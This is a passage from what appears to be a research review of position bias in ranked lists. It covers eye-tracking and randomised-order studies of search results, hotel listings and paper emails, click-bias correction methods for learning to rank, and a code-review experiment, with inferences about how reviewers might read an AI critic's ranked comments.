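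In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded from these counts that people had substantial trust in Google. In their 2007 article they concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture. This caution is justified, because the counts include pages on which the student clicked the first result without looking at the second. A person who reads from the top and accepts the first satisfactory result would produce a similar pattern without trusting the ranking. A stricter test would include only pages on which the person had looked at both results before clicking.

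Reversing the whole page changed where students clicked less than it would have if they had chosen purely on merit. The average rank of clicked results rose from 2.66 in the normal condition to 4.03 in the reversed one. If students had chosen the same results as before, it would have risen to about 8.3, because reversing a ten-item list moves the top results to the bottom. The actual increase was only about a quarter as large.

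Students responded to the reversed ranking by looking at lower results more often and making fewer clicks per query, 0.64 instead of 0.80. The results they clicked were also worse, with an average rank of 2.45 in the judges' order compared with 2.10 in the normal condition. This loss is modest for a complete reversal, which suggests that some of Google's lower results were also usable. According to Pan and colleagues, students in the degraded conditions examined the results more closely but still had a lower success rate.

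### A full reversal in Dublin

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, carried out a similar experiment without eye tracking. They paid 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 questions about computing, such as who invented the programming language Java. The students used a simulated Google that returned stored results, and all believed it was real. Each student saw some lists in Google's order and others in reverse.

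Google's top item received 70 per cent of first clicks in the normal order, but 10 per cent when the list was reversed and it appeared at the bottom. Google's tenth item rose from 2 per cent at the bottom to 41 per cent at the top. A separate group of 14 students ranked a sample of the same results, shown in random order, and agreed closely with Google, so the items that gained clicks in the reversed list were generally ones that people considered poor.

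The quality of a result still had a large effect. If only position had mattered, the top position would have kept its 70 per cent share whichever result was in it. Keane and colleagues describe people as partially biased, because they sometimes went to the bottom of the list to find the best result.

They doubt that trust is the main reason and suggest that people "satisfice", or take the first result that seems good enough. They cite earlier work by O'Brien and Keane, who found the same bias when results appeared as simple text lists. In that work, people were also more likely to click a good result when the results above it were poor, as the cascade model predicts.

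Satisficing explains the 41 per cent only if Google's tenth result often looked good enough. That is possible, because a few lists had one outstanding result while others had several good ones. If the preference for the top was just as strong on lists with only one good result, satisficing would be a poor explanation and trust would be a better one.

### Moving one good result down the list

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, varied the position of the best result for each task instead of reversing the whole page, which changes ten results at once. They placed the best result first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth. They recorded the eye movements of 18 people aged 18 to 50 using Microsoft's MSN Search, and counted gazes of at least 100 milliseconds. Each person did six tasks that involved finding a particular website and six that involved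 finding a fact, with the best result in a different place each time.

| Place of the target | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website task: looked at target | 100% | 89% | 72% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Website task: clicked target | 78% | 83% | 39% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Fact task: looked at target | 94% | 94% | 89% | 44% | 39% | 22% |
| Fact task: clicked target | 89% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 6% | 0% |

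Each percentage comes from 18 searches, so one person accounts for 5 to 6 points, but some of the gaps are still very large. When the target of a fact task was in fourth place, 16 of the 18 people looked at it but only three clicked it. People often lingered on a target without then clicking it. Across both types of task, when the target was in one of the four lowest places, people clicked the first result 46 per cent of the time.

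When the target was in second or fourth place in the fact tasks, most of the people who did not click it had looked at it. This is stronger evidence for trust bias than the Cornell click counts. In the lower places, most of those who did not click the target had not looked at it, so trust is not needed to explain their choice. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people trusted the search engine more when looking for facts. Their participants also expected to find what they wanted in the top five results, rating their agreement 5.78 out of 7 on average.

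The type of task may matter because it affects how easily people can recognise the right result. People can usually recognise a homepage from its title and address, but they may not be able to tell from a short extract whether a page contains a particular fact. If they can't tell which result is best, it may be sensible to rely on the ranking, which would fit Ma's model of a rational user.

In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) point out that Guan and Cutrell's other results may also have looked relevant. They removed most of this uncertainty by using pages with one result that led to the answer and nine that shared words with the question but were obviously about something else. Each of 24 desktop users was shown the correct result once at each of the ten ranks. For comparison, one further page had no correct result and another had unaltered Bing results.

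People clicked the correct result in 79 per cent of searches when it was ranked first and 21 per cent when it was ranked tenth. Almost all of this decline seems to come from people not looking at the correct result. They clicked it in 88 per cent of the 120 searches in which they looked at it for at least a second, and this share did not fall when the result was ranked lower. When they looked at it for less than 200 milliseconds or not at all, they typed a new query 85 per cent of the time.

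The one-second limit exaggerates how reliably looking leads to a click, because people may look longer at a result they have already decided to choose. In another 45 searches, people looked at the correct result for between 200 milliseconds and one second, and clicked it in only 26. Including these searches lowers the click rate to 80 per cent. Abualsaud and Smucker still report no sign of a rank effect with the 200-millisecond limit.

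The two experiments are compatible if trust matters mainly when several results look plausible. When Abualsaud and Smucker showed a page with no correct result, 22 of 24 people searched again and only two clicked anything. Trust did not make people choose obviously wrong results. Neither experiment included critiques, but by analogy, a reviewer would probably reject an absurd critique even if the critic ranked it first. An invalid critique that sounds reasonable would be more dangerous, especially if checking it takes effort.

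### How far people read before acting

The cascade model assumes that people read results strictly from top to bottom and stop at the one they click. The Cornell students did read from top to bottom on average. But before clicking the third result, they had looked at the first in 73.9 per cent of cases and the second in 82.6 per cent, whereas the model predicts 100 per cent for both. They had also looked at the fourth result in 47.8 per cent of cases, whereas the model predicts zero. Some of the missing looks are measurement errors, but errors are unlikely to explain why people so often looked one place below the result they clicked.

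People also differ in how far they read. Abualsaud and Smucker divided their desktop users into 13 "economic" readers, who look at few results and decide quickly, and 11 "exhaustive" ones. Economic readers looked at an average of 3.8 results and acted after 5.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 results and 9.5 seconds for exhaustive readers. The division is somewhat arbitrary, because total fixations per person varied widely without forming two clear groups.

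Seven results fitted on the desktop screen, and economic readers seldom looked below them, while exhaustive readers often did. An average examination rate at a given rank can therefore combine people who almost always look with people who almost never do. If reviewers of critiques differ in the same way, a single θ for each rank would describe few of them well.

Expectations also seem to affect how far people read. Assistants who did not know the study's purpose rated each query as strong or weak, counting vague, ambiguous or misspelt queries as weak. Economic readers looked at 4.1 results after a strong query and 3.1 after a weak one. The quality of the results can't explain this, because the researchers showed the same prepared pages after any query that contained a relevant word. People apparently sensed that their query was poor and gave up sooner. But they chose their own queries, so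 the difference could also reflect how hard they were trying. A reviewer who expects a critic to be unreliable might likewise stop reading early, although no eye-tracking study has tested this.

### A German repetition

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment with German students. They collected complete data from 25 people in April 2016, again using normal, swapped and reversed results. They wrote new tasks about Hamburg and Germany and counted fixations of at least 50 milliseconds.

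Students spent more time on the results page when the results were reordered, averaging 16.5 seconds in the normal condition, 23.4 seconds in the swapped condition and 37.6 seconds in the reversed condition. The average number of fixations also rose, from 56.9 to 79.6 to 140.4. Students looked at the top two positions about as much in the reversed condition as in the others, even though those positions held Google's two lowest-ranked results.

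The effect of position on clicks had weakened. Google's top result received up to 80 per cent of first clicks in the normal condition, about 55 per cent when it was second and about 50 per cent when it was tenth. In Dublin, its share had fallen to 10 per cent when it was last. In a statistical model of the German data, position had more effect than relevance on how often students looked at a result, but relevance had much more effect on clicks. Position still affected clicks significantly, and some results that nobody clicked at the bottom of the page received clicks when they moved to the top.

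Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching since the original study, or that their participants were unusual. Most of them studied library science, information management or related subjects, and may have taken courses on web searching. The groups were also small, so chance could explain some of the difference from the Cornell results.

Two changes in the method could have had the same effect. The German students could not type their own queries, so anyone who disliked the results had to read further down, whereas the Cornell students could search again. The German students also rated relevance themselves after finishing each task, and they may have rated a result highly because they had clicked it and found the answer there. This could make relevance seem to predict clicks better than it did when the students were choosing, although Schultheiß and colleagues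 think the personal ratings make their results more valid.

### Clicks and trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* reports three experiments involving 3,196 people recruited online. Participants saw a Google-style page of ten results about Covid-19, chose the one they would click, and then rated how trustworthy one or more results were. Rank affected clicks but not how trustworthy people found accurate results.

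The order of the accurate results was random, so position did not indicate quality. In the first experiment, an accurate result in first place had a 22 per cent chance of being the one clicked, compared with the 10 per cent expected if position had no effect. Across the experiments, the odds of a click fell by 16 per cent with each step down. At that rate, the odds in tenth place are about a fifth of those in first. Participants had to scroll to the bottom before continuing, so every result appeared on their screens, although they may not have looked at each one.

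Participants strongly distrusted results that contained misinformation, even near the top, and rarely clicked them. One high-ranked false result did not reduce trust in the accurate results below it. This suggests that a reviewer who spots an invalid critique at the top of a list would not necessarily dismiss the next one. However, the false results included blatant claims such as "Covid is a hoax", and a subtle mistake in a critique might have a different effect.

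The rating method may have made any effect of rank on perceived trustworthiness harder to find. After participants made their choice, the researchers showed the page again with one result highlighted and the others greyed out. This focused participants on a single result and could have removed a bias that affects people when they skim. If so, asking reviewers to assess critiques one at a time could also reduce the effect of rank. The experiments did not compare ratings with and without highlighting, so they don't show whether it removed such a bias.

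### Whether people notice a bad ranking

Participants in these experiments noticed that the top results were poor, but not that someone had changed the order. No Cornell student suspected manipulation, and every student in Dublin thought the simulated search engine was Google. Participants consistently worked harder when good results were lower down. In Guan and Cutrell's experiment, they looked at an average of 3.5 results when the target was first and 6.1 when it was eighth.

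Extra effort did not always lead to success, because people did not always use it to read the rest of the list. When the target was placed low, Guan and Cutrell's participants typed a new query without clicking anything 15 per cent of the time on website tasks, but only 4 per cent of the time on fact tasks, where they more often tried the top results. A page that looks promising may be useless, and people find this out only after opening it.

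Joachims and colleagues looked at cases in which a student skipped one result and clicked another below it. The judges also preferred the lower result in 80.8 per cent of comparisons in the first phase and 83 per cent in the reversed condition, so people could evidently still compare results well when the ranking was bad. If the same pattern holds for critiques, which nobody has tested, accepting the third comment after rejecting the first would be stronger evidence of its merit than accepting the first would be of the first's.

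A reviewer has fewer ways to respond to a bad list than someone using a search engine. The searcher can search again for new results, but many critique displays may offer only the comments already on the screen. The reviewer can read on, as the German students had to, or decide that the critic has produced no useful comments.

### Recent eye-tracking of other layouts

Newer studies have tested layouts other than a single column of text results. De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Riding the Carousel*, analysed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films from a Netflix-style page. The page had ten rows, one for each genre, and people could swipe sideways to see more films in a row. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) describes the recordings as the only eye-tracking dataset for this kind of display.

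People usually looked first at the top-left film. They tended to move down the page, but went back and forth between the top two rows unusually often. The researchers randomised the order of the genres, with each appearing equally often in every row, so the popularity of particular genres cannot explain the preference for the upper rows. Within a row, however, the most popular films were always on the left, so the preference for the left could reflect popularity as well as position.

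People did not always read in ranked order. After swiping to the next five films, they tended to look from right to left, so they reached the most popular of the new films last. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues recommend reordering the films to allow for this. If an interface for critiques hides some comments behind a button, its designers would need to check where reviewers look after pressing it, because reviewers may not start at the top of the list.

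How often a look leads to a click also depends on the kind of item. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) added detailed labels to 2,776 recorded searches on real Google pages. People looked at 99.7 per cent of the advertisement carousels at the top of the page, but these carousels received only 10 per cent of all clicks in the collection. People looked at 44 per cent of the "People Also Ask" boxes but clicked them only twice in the collection. The click rate at the top of a modern search page therefore depends heavily on whether the top item is an advertisement or an ordinary result.

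### How far the samples and settings matter

Most of the eye-tracking experiments used students, and all the reordering experiments that tracked eyes had small groups. Abualsaud and Smucker had such trouble calibrating their eye tracker that they stopped accepting people who wore glasses or mascara or had long eyelashes. Those exclusions probably matter little for position bias, but older reviewers with specialist knowledge could read quite differently from undergraduates.

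The small number of participants makes the sizes of the effects uncertain. Joachims and colleagues tested their click counts as if each results page were independent, but a handful of students produced all 85 pages in the normal condition. One student who habitually clicked the first result could have contributed many of those clicks, so the evidence is weaker than 85 independent pages would provide. The existence of a position effect is much more certain than its size, because the effect also appeared in Dublin, in Germany and in the large online experiments with random order.

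Position bias does not depend on Google's name. Guan and Cutrell found it with MSN Search, and O'Brien and Keane found it in plain lists. In the first experiment on trustworthiness, some participants saw results attributed to DuckDuckGo, and rank still affected clicks after the researchers controlled for the search engine. But this is little evidence about whether trust strengthens the effect, because participants trusted the two engines almost equally (79 per cent trusted DuckDuckGo and 78 per cent trusted Google). Reviewers might trust a new AI critic much less than a familiar search engine, or just as readily.

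Clicking a search result is also a smaller commitment than accepting a critique. The Cornell students chose from a title and a few lines of text, usually within seconds, and could go back if the page didn't help. A reviewer can normally read the whole critique and compare it with the work before accepting it. Reviewers who make that comparison should be less influenced by rank than people choosing which page to open. If a reviewer accepts a mistaken comment without checking it, there is no later step at which to discover the mistake.

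## Randomised order and click logs in live search, recommendation and paper lists

Laboratory studies of ranked lists usually use small groups of people doing assigned tasks. Websites and mailing lists can vary the order for many thousands of people pursuing their own aims, and can record purchases or citations as well as clicks. They rarely record where people look, so studies of live lists measure the total effect of position better than they explain it.

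### Swapping two search results

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, ran an experiment from 7 to 25 April 2016 in which it swapped the second and third results for about half the traffic to its full-text search. The analysis covered 295,129 search sessions, including 137,416 with the swap.

In both groups, the result in second place got more clicks than the one in third. People in the swapped group therefore clicked the result that the search engine rated lower more often than the one it rated higher. Quality also mattered, because each place got more clicks when it held the higher-rated result. All of these differences were statistically significant. Moving a result by one place evidently affected clicks more than the gap in quality between two neighbouring results did, though that gap may often have been small.

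The experiment's control group was flawed because Wikimedia put everyone it had not assigned to the swap into it, probably including all the people whose browsers had stored an older version of the logging script. Control sessions averaged 1.77 searches, compared with 1.49 in the swapped group. The extra searches may explain why more control sessions included a click, although the share of results pages with a click did not differ significantly. Comparing second and third place within the swapped group avoids the problem because it involves the same people.

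People in the swapped group also stayed longer on the pages they opened and scrolled more. Wikimedia found this counterintuitive and suggested that the people who clicked in one group may have differed in motivation or experience from those who clicked in the other.

### Hotels in random order

Expedia, an online travel agency, showed some customers hotels in random order. Ursu analysed 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013 in *The Power of Rankings* (2016), a dissertation that led to a 2018 journal article. About a third of the searches returned hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's normal ranking.

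In the randomly ordered lists, hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in 21st place or lower, after controlling for price, star rating and other characteristics. The advantage was 2.7 points for the sixth to tenth places and 0.8 points for the 16th to 20th.

But rank had no detectable effect on whether people who clicked on a hotel booked it. The estimated difference in bookings per click between the first five places and the 21st or lower was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.55. Since 6.7 per cent of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, the data rule out a large effect but not a small one. Hotels near the top still got more bookings overall because more people clicked on them.

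Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. Ursu's random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from Expedia putting better-matched hotels at the top. An analyst with only the logs from the normal ranking might instead have concluded that a high rank persuades people to book.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click and oversampled those that ended in a booking, so the results may not apply to people who left without clicking. People also chose which hotels to click, even when the order was random. Someone who clicks the 25th hotel has read far down the list and may be unusually determined to book, which could hide a small preference for hotels near the top.

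Ursu also used Expedia's "opaque offers" to investigate why people clicked near the top. These offers advertise an unnamed hotel at a discount, and Expedia usually put them in 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd place. An offer pushes the hotels below it down by one place without changing their order. People were less likely to click a hotel when an offer had pushed it down. Ursu concludes that people clicked lower hotels less because reaching them took effort, not because they expected those hotels to be worse.

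This conclusion assumes that people judge a hotel by its order among the hotels and ignore the advertisements. Someone who thinks that anything in sixth place must be worse than anything in fifth would behave the same way. The discounted offer could also draw attention away from the hotels beneath it.

Ursu estimated the effect in dollars, using a model in which people weigh the likely benefit of opening another hotel's page against the effort. Being one place lower on the list was equivalent to $2.64 on average. Earlier studies of hotel searches without randomised order had put it as high as $35. In a simulation, ordering hotels by their estimated value to customers was worth an average of $28.69 per customer, and at least 40 per cent of this came from reduced search effort. A bias towards the top can therefore help people when the ranking is good.

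If reviewers behaved like Expedia's customers, a critic's ranking would affect which comments they opened but not which they accepted after opening them. This inference from hotels may not hold, because people booking a hotel are spending their own money and can look at photographs and other guests' reviews before they decide. A reviewer can accept a two-sentence comment without checking anything, and so may never judge it on its merits.

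### An email to economists

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly list of its new working papers, about 20 on average. During the period studied, papers appeared in order of their serial numbers, which the NBER assigned as staff finished administrative checks. The order was therefore not meant to put better papers first, whereas people using Expedia or Google can reasonably assume that the company has put good items first.

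Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers that appeared in the same week's email. They used 2,110 papers from 2013 and 2014 to study views and downloads, and 2,018 from 2012 and 2013 to study citations. Papers listed first got 33 per cent more views, 29 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations. These figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model read directly as percentages, and converting them exactly would give about 39, 34 and 31 per cent.

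The effect on citations is much less certain than the effect on views. Within the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 52 per cent for citations and from about 20 to 46 per cent for views. It would be surprising if citations rose almost as much as views, because the extra readers a prominent position attracts are presumably less interested in the paper than those who would have found it anyway.

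The comparison depends on the order being unrelated to quality. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first. The day of submission and the length of the checks affected the order, but Feenberg and colleagues found no relationship between either factor and citations. The employee who compiled the list said that no author had ever asked her about placement. About half of subscribers received a list tailored to their interests, where a paper could appear higher than in the full list. This probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

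Expertise reduced the effect only slightly. Among readers with email addresses from American universities, the first paper got about 28 per cent more views and 26 per cent more downloads, compared with 34 and 31 per cent among all readers in the same version of the analysis. These readers could judge a paper's title and abstract, but they still had to decide which titles to read.

Views fell by about 1.2 per cent with each place down the list, but the first paper got an additional boost, and the last got 16 per cent more views and 23 per cent more downloads than the general decline would predict. The second paper had no significant advantage. Feenberg and colleagues think skimming explains this pattern better than a systematic search, with readers who are short of time or interrupted glancing at a few prominent places. If readers instead worked down the list until they had found enough papers,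 interest should fall gradually and the last paper should do worst. The researchers also suggest that people who return to the email later may remember the first and last titles best, much as in a recall test.

Other comparisons provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Being first increased views by about 39 per cent in emails with more than 20 papers and 30 per cent in shorter ones. The effect was smaller in July and August, when academics may be less busy, but the summer estimates are imprecise. When the first paper had a star author, the second seemed to get fewer downloads, possibly because some readers had already found what they wanted. This evidence is very limited, since only five weeks of emails began with such a paper.

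Earlier studies of paper lists are harder to interpret. Haque and Ginsparg studied how position affected citations and readership for astrophysics and high-energy physics papers on arXiv, an online research archive. Feenberg and colleagues object that authors may have been able to influence the order. Authors who try to reach the top of a list may also have stronger papers, or promote them harder, so position may not explain their extra citations. Novarese and Wilson randomised the order of papers in announcements from RePEc, an economics database, and the first paper got more downloads. But subscribers were used to seeing the papers thought most valuable first, so trust in the usual order could explain the result.

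The NBER study suggests that readers of a critique could strongly favour its first comment even if the critic did not sort its comments at all. Telling reviewers that the order is arbitrary might reduce their trust in the top comment without getting anyone to read the eighth. This too is an inference, and the settings differ. Economists skim the email to find a few papers worth their time, whereas a reviewer may have a duty to consider every comment.

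### How clicks affect the next ranking

Many websites train their ranking systems on past clicks, so the advantage of a high place can outlast the list that created it. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) explain in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* that a new ranking model may inherit and reinforce the biases of its predecessor. The digital library study described earlier shows how click data can become misleading, since higher ranks drew more clicks even after the recommendations had been shuffled.

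The bias can also spread to items that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a travel website has long placed tours with many photographs near the top, where their position earns them extra clicks. A model trained on those clicks may learn that photographs make a tour relevant, and rank any new tour that has many of them highly. People then click the new tours because they are at the top, which seems to confirm what the model learned. A critic trained on the comments that reviewers accept could go wrong in the same way. For example, if it used to rank comments about missing details first, it could learn to write more of them.

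Clicks can fall steeply with rank. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated clicks at rates very close to those in real Baidu logs. The rate was 42 per cent for the first result, 16 per cent for the second, 6 per cent for the fifth and 4 per cent for the tenth. Part of this decline occurs because better results tend to be ranked higher, and a system trained on the clicks needs a way to estimate how much.

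### Weighting clicks from a swap experiment

Inverse propensity scoring, which reweights clicks by rank, could break this loop, but researchers first need to know how often people examine each rank. They can estimate this with a swap experiment.

In the Cornell experiment, the click rate of Google's top result fell from 42 per cent in first place to 12 per cent in second. Under the position-based model, if everyone examines the first place, then 29 per cent of people (12/42) examine the second, so each click there should count as 3.5 clicks.

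Niu and colleagues explain that the weighted clicks give an unbiased measure of a ranking's performance if that model is right, the estimated chances are accurate and every relevant result has some chance of being examined.

The Cornell data also allow a rough test of the model. If examination depends only on rank, Google's second result should produce the same ratio as its top one. Its click rates of 34 and 8 per cent give a ratio of 0.24, compared with 0.29 for the top result. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance.

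The eye-tracking data are harder to reconcile with the model. Before clicking, students spent nearly as long looking at the second result as at the first, so the share who examined the second was probably well above 29 per cent. The weight of 3.5 must therefore include other effects of position, such as trust, which reweighting generally cannot remove.

### Estimating examination without an experiment

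Many companies are reluctant to run experiments that randomise the order of results. Petrov and colleagues, who work for the travel website Viator, report that companies often plan user tests months in advance and that managers may resist giving up traffic for exploration. Researchers therefore often have to use ordinary logs to estimate how likely users were to look at each result.

One shortcut is to assume that the chance of examination follows a curve, such as 1 divided by the rank raised to some power. The choice of power matters a great deal, because a click in third place counts as three clicks with a power of 1 and as nine with a power of 2. A simple curve may also be wrong for a page with several columns.

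A more flexible method, regression-based expectation-maximisation, starts with guesses for examination and relevance and improves them in turn. Suppose the current guesses are a 40 per cent chance that a person examines a result and a 50 per cent chance that they would find it relevant, and the result gets no click. Either the person examined and rejected it, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or they didn't examine it, with probability 0.6. The chance that they examined it is therefore 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent. The algorithm makes this calculation across the log, updates its guesses, and repeats until they barely change. It predicts relevance from the features of each result, so it can combine evidence from similar results at different ranks.

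This works only if similar results appear at different ranks. Ma cites work from 2025 and 2026 on a common type of model with separate components for examination and relevance. That work found that such models may be unable to identify either quantity unless some results change places or the features of results at different ranks overlap enough.

### Failures of the correction

Data from Baidu suggest that these problems matter in practice. Baidu released real users' clicks and separate expert ratings of relevance, so researchers could train a system on the clicks and check it against the ratings. According to Ma, Hager and colleagues found in 2024 that standard propensity corrections did not consistently improve agreement with the expert ratings.

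Position may still affect Baidu's users despite this finding. The result could arise because the position-based model describes their reading badly, or because Baidu's ranking is good enough to make position and relevance hard to separate. Simulations often avoid the second problem by starting with a weak ranking. The clicks and the expert ratings may also measure different things, since a page that an expert considers relevant may not be the one most people want. In that case, even a perfect correction for position might not bring the clicks closer to the ratings.

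Niu and colleagues showed in a simulation how a correction can make a ranking worse. They created ten groups of users, some of whom rarely looked beyond the first result while others read the whole list. The groups also tended to type different queries. The researchers trained ranking systems on a million simulated searches and scored the top five results against expert ratings, with 1 as a perfect score.

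| Training method | Examination chances known | Examination chances estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks, no correction | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| One weight for each rank | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| A separate weight for each user group and rank | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Weights averaged over the users who typed the query | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| Expert ratings instead of clicks | 0.713 | 0.713 |

The standard correction, which uses one weight for each rank, helped only slightly even when the researchers supplied the true average chance that users examined a result at each rank. When the system had to estimate that chance from the log, it did worse than a system that used raw clicks.

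### Allowing for different users

The standard correction fails here because it applies the average examination rate to every query, although the rate varies between queries. Suppose that users examine the second place 40 per cent of the time on average, but those who type a particular query examine it 50 per cent of the time. If the result there has a relevance of 0.6, they will click it in 30 per cent of searches. The standard correction divides 0.3 by 0.4 and gives a relevance of 0.75, whereas dividing by 0.5 gives the correct 0.6.

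One solution is to give each user their own weights, but the results then depend heavily on a few clicks. Suppose two people type a query equally often, but one examines the fifth place 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A click there counts as 1.1 clicks if it comes from the first person and 10 if it comes from the second. Niu and colleagues instead average the examination chances of everyone who types the query. Here the average is 50 per cent, so every click there counts as two. They prove that this method is also unbiased under their assumptions and that its estimates vary less.

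The researchers also tested the method on 299,417 real searches by 5,168 people on a commercial search engine, and it again performed best. Some groups looked almost entirely at the first result, while others read much further or seemed to favour places in the middle of the list. The evidence is promising but limited. The test used expert-style ratings for only 360 queries, and these were produced partly with an AI model. In the simulations, the researchers deliberately increased the differences between users' queries, which makes the problem the method addresses more serious.

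The method assumes that all users agree about what is relevant. This may be more reasonable for critiques than for search results, since whether a flaw is real does not depend on who reads the comment. But reviewers may well differ in how far down the list they read. If the most patient reviewers get the hardest work to judge, using one set of weights for all reviewers would lead to inaccurate assessments of the comments on that work.

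### Using unexplained differences in rank

*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2026) applies a control function, a method from economics that uses the unexplained part of one process to correct the analysis of another. This approach does not estimate examination.

Their method first trains a model to predict, from an item's features, where the old system would have placed it. If the model predicts third place but the item appeared in sixth, the unexplained difference is 3. A second model then learns to predict clicks from the features and from terms that multiply each feature by this difference. These extra terms are meant to account for the effect of position, so the finished system sets them to zero when it ranks new items.

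The unexplained differences alone are not enough, because the researchers calculate them from the same ranks and features that caused the problem. The method also works only if the old ranking was more erratic for some kinds of items than for others. For example, a system may make larger errors with new products because it has little information about them. Islam and colleagues found such variation in all three standard search datasets they tested.

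Another condition is harder to check. Hidden factors may influence both an item's rank and its clicks, but the strength of this link must not vary with the item's features. Islam and colleagues argue that this holds because the features are fixed before anyone clicks, but that timing alone does not guarantee it. For example, a fashionable brand might raise both an item's rank and its clicks, and do so more for clothes than for books.

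With simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection, the method scored 0.801 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.788 and 0.789 for two other corrections that used the same ranking algorithm. Islam and colleagues report that it also did better than existing methods on real clicks from Baidu. In most of their tests, they chose the settings using expert ratings, and many companies would not have such ratings. The researchers also propose a way to choose settings from clicks alone, by first removing the part of each click that the unexplained rank differences predict.

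### Asking a language model about relevance

Petrov and colleagues tried to separate relevance from position by using an independent measure of relevance. They took 8,439 searches from Viator's logs for March to May 2025 and had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, score each tour's relevance to the search from 0 to 100. They then compared clicks on tours with the same score in different positions. For example, if tours that score 80 get clicks in 10 per cent of displays in first place and 4 per cent in fifth, they would estimate that people examine the fifth place 40 per cent as often as the first.

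Viator shows its tours in a grid, and the estimated chance that people would examine a tour did not fall steadily from left to right. In the second row, people seemed about 10 per cent more likely to examine the fourth tour than the third, perhaps because the fourth is at the edge of the screen. In the third row, which people usually have to scroll to see, the difference between left and right almost disappeared. A system that treated the grid as one long list would not account for either pattern.

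The method assumes that tours with the same score are equally relevant on average wherever they appear. To check this, Petrov and colleagues repeated the calculation separately for tours with fair, good and excellent scores and got nearly identical curves. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because Viator's ranking may use information that the language model lacks, such as which tours customers have booked before. If that information moved better tours up by a similar amount in all three groups, the curves would match and still exaggerate the effect of position.

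A ranking system trained with these estimates performed as well as Viator's existing one on a standard measure and about 2 per cent better on a weighted version. The weighted version gives more weight to searches in which the customer booked a tour that Viator had placed far down the page. The existing ranking did badly on those searches, so the weighted measure would tend to favour any different ranking. For example, a simple word-matching method scored 42 per cent below Viator's ranking on the standard measure but only 11 per cent below on the weighted one. The planned live test would be better evidence.

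A similar approach could help measure position bias among reviewers, although none of these researchers studied critiques. A second model would score each comment's validity, and researchers would compare how often reviewers accepted comments with the same score at different ranks. The scores could not come from the critic that sorted the list, because comments it scored equally would nearly always appear close together.

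### AI-written answers above the results

People can also leave a relevant result unclicked because they have already found what they need. Ma describes a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues that accounts for this by adding a correction for each query to the usual correction for each rank.

The AI-written answers that search engines now place above some results make this problem more important. Someone satisfied with the answer has no reason to click anything below it, and a standard click log does not distinguish them from someone who found every result useless. Under the cascade model, the answer acts like a very good first item and should reduce clicks at every rank below it. The reduction should be largest for simple factual questions, which a short answer can settle, so a single set of weights would be wrong by different amounts for different queries.

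A search engine could measure how an AI answer affects clicks by withholding it from a random sample of people who type the same queries. Comparing click rates on pages with and without an answer would not isolate this effect, because search engines may show answers mainly for questions that would have led to few clicks anyway. The same experiment could test a critique display that puts an AI-written verdict above the individual comments, since reviewers who accept the verdict may never reach the comments.

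## Order effects among code reviewers, debuggers and relevance assessors

People who use a search engine, book a hotel or skim an email of new papers can ignore most of the list. But someone who reviews a colleague's code before it goes into a product is supposed to look at every changed file, even after finding a defect, because any of the remaining files could contain a serious one.

That duty should make people less likely to stop early the way searchers do in the cascade model. But a reviewer can look at every file and still give the last one less care than the first.

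Code review is also a useful test because the most popular tools list files alphabetically by folder and file name. Reviewers have no reason to think a file near the top deserves more attention than one near the bottom, so trust in the ranking is unlikely to explain any difference.

Debugging and relevance assessment also resemble reading critiques, in different ways. Programmers debugging a failure can use tools that list suspicious lines of code with a score beside each, much like a critic's output. Relevance assessors, who judge documents so that researchers can measure how well search engines work, must record a judgement on every document they receive.

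### The same defect in the first file and the last

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted defects in code to find out whether a file's position affects what reviewers notice. They wrote a change to five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and put one defect in each of two files. They randomly assigned developers to see one of those two files first and the other last, or the reverse. They renamed the files so that both orders were alphabetical. They asked the developers to review the code as they normally would and did not mention the defects.

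One defect was a corner case, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly. According to the notes in the file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10 per cent discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one branch in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program applied the United Kingdom shipping rate and then continued to the rule for unlisted countries, which doubled the price.

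Of the 372 people who opened the online experiment, 106 finished it and met the conditions for inclusion. The researchers excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Of the 106 participants, 72 were software developers.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
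| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner case were 64 per cent lower when its file came last. In last place, 18 people found the defect and 32 missed it, compared with 34 who found it and 22 who missed it in first place. The probability of finding it fell less sharply, from 61 to 36 per cent, but the drop is still large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

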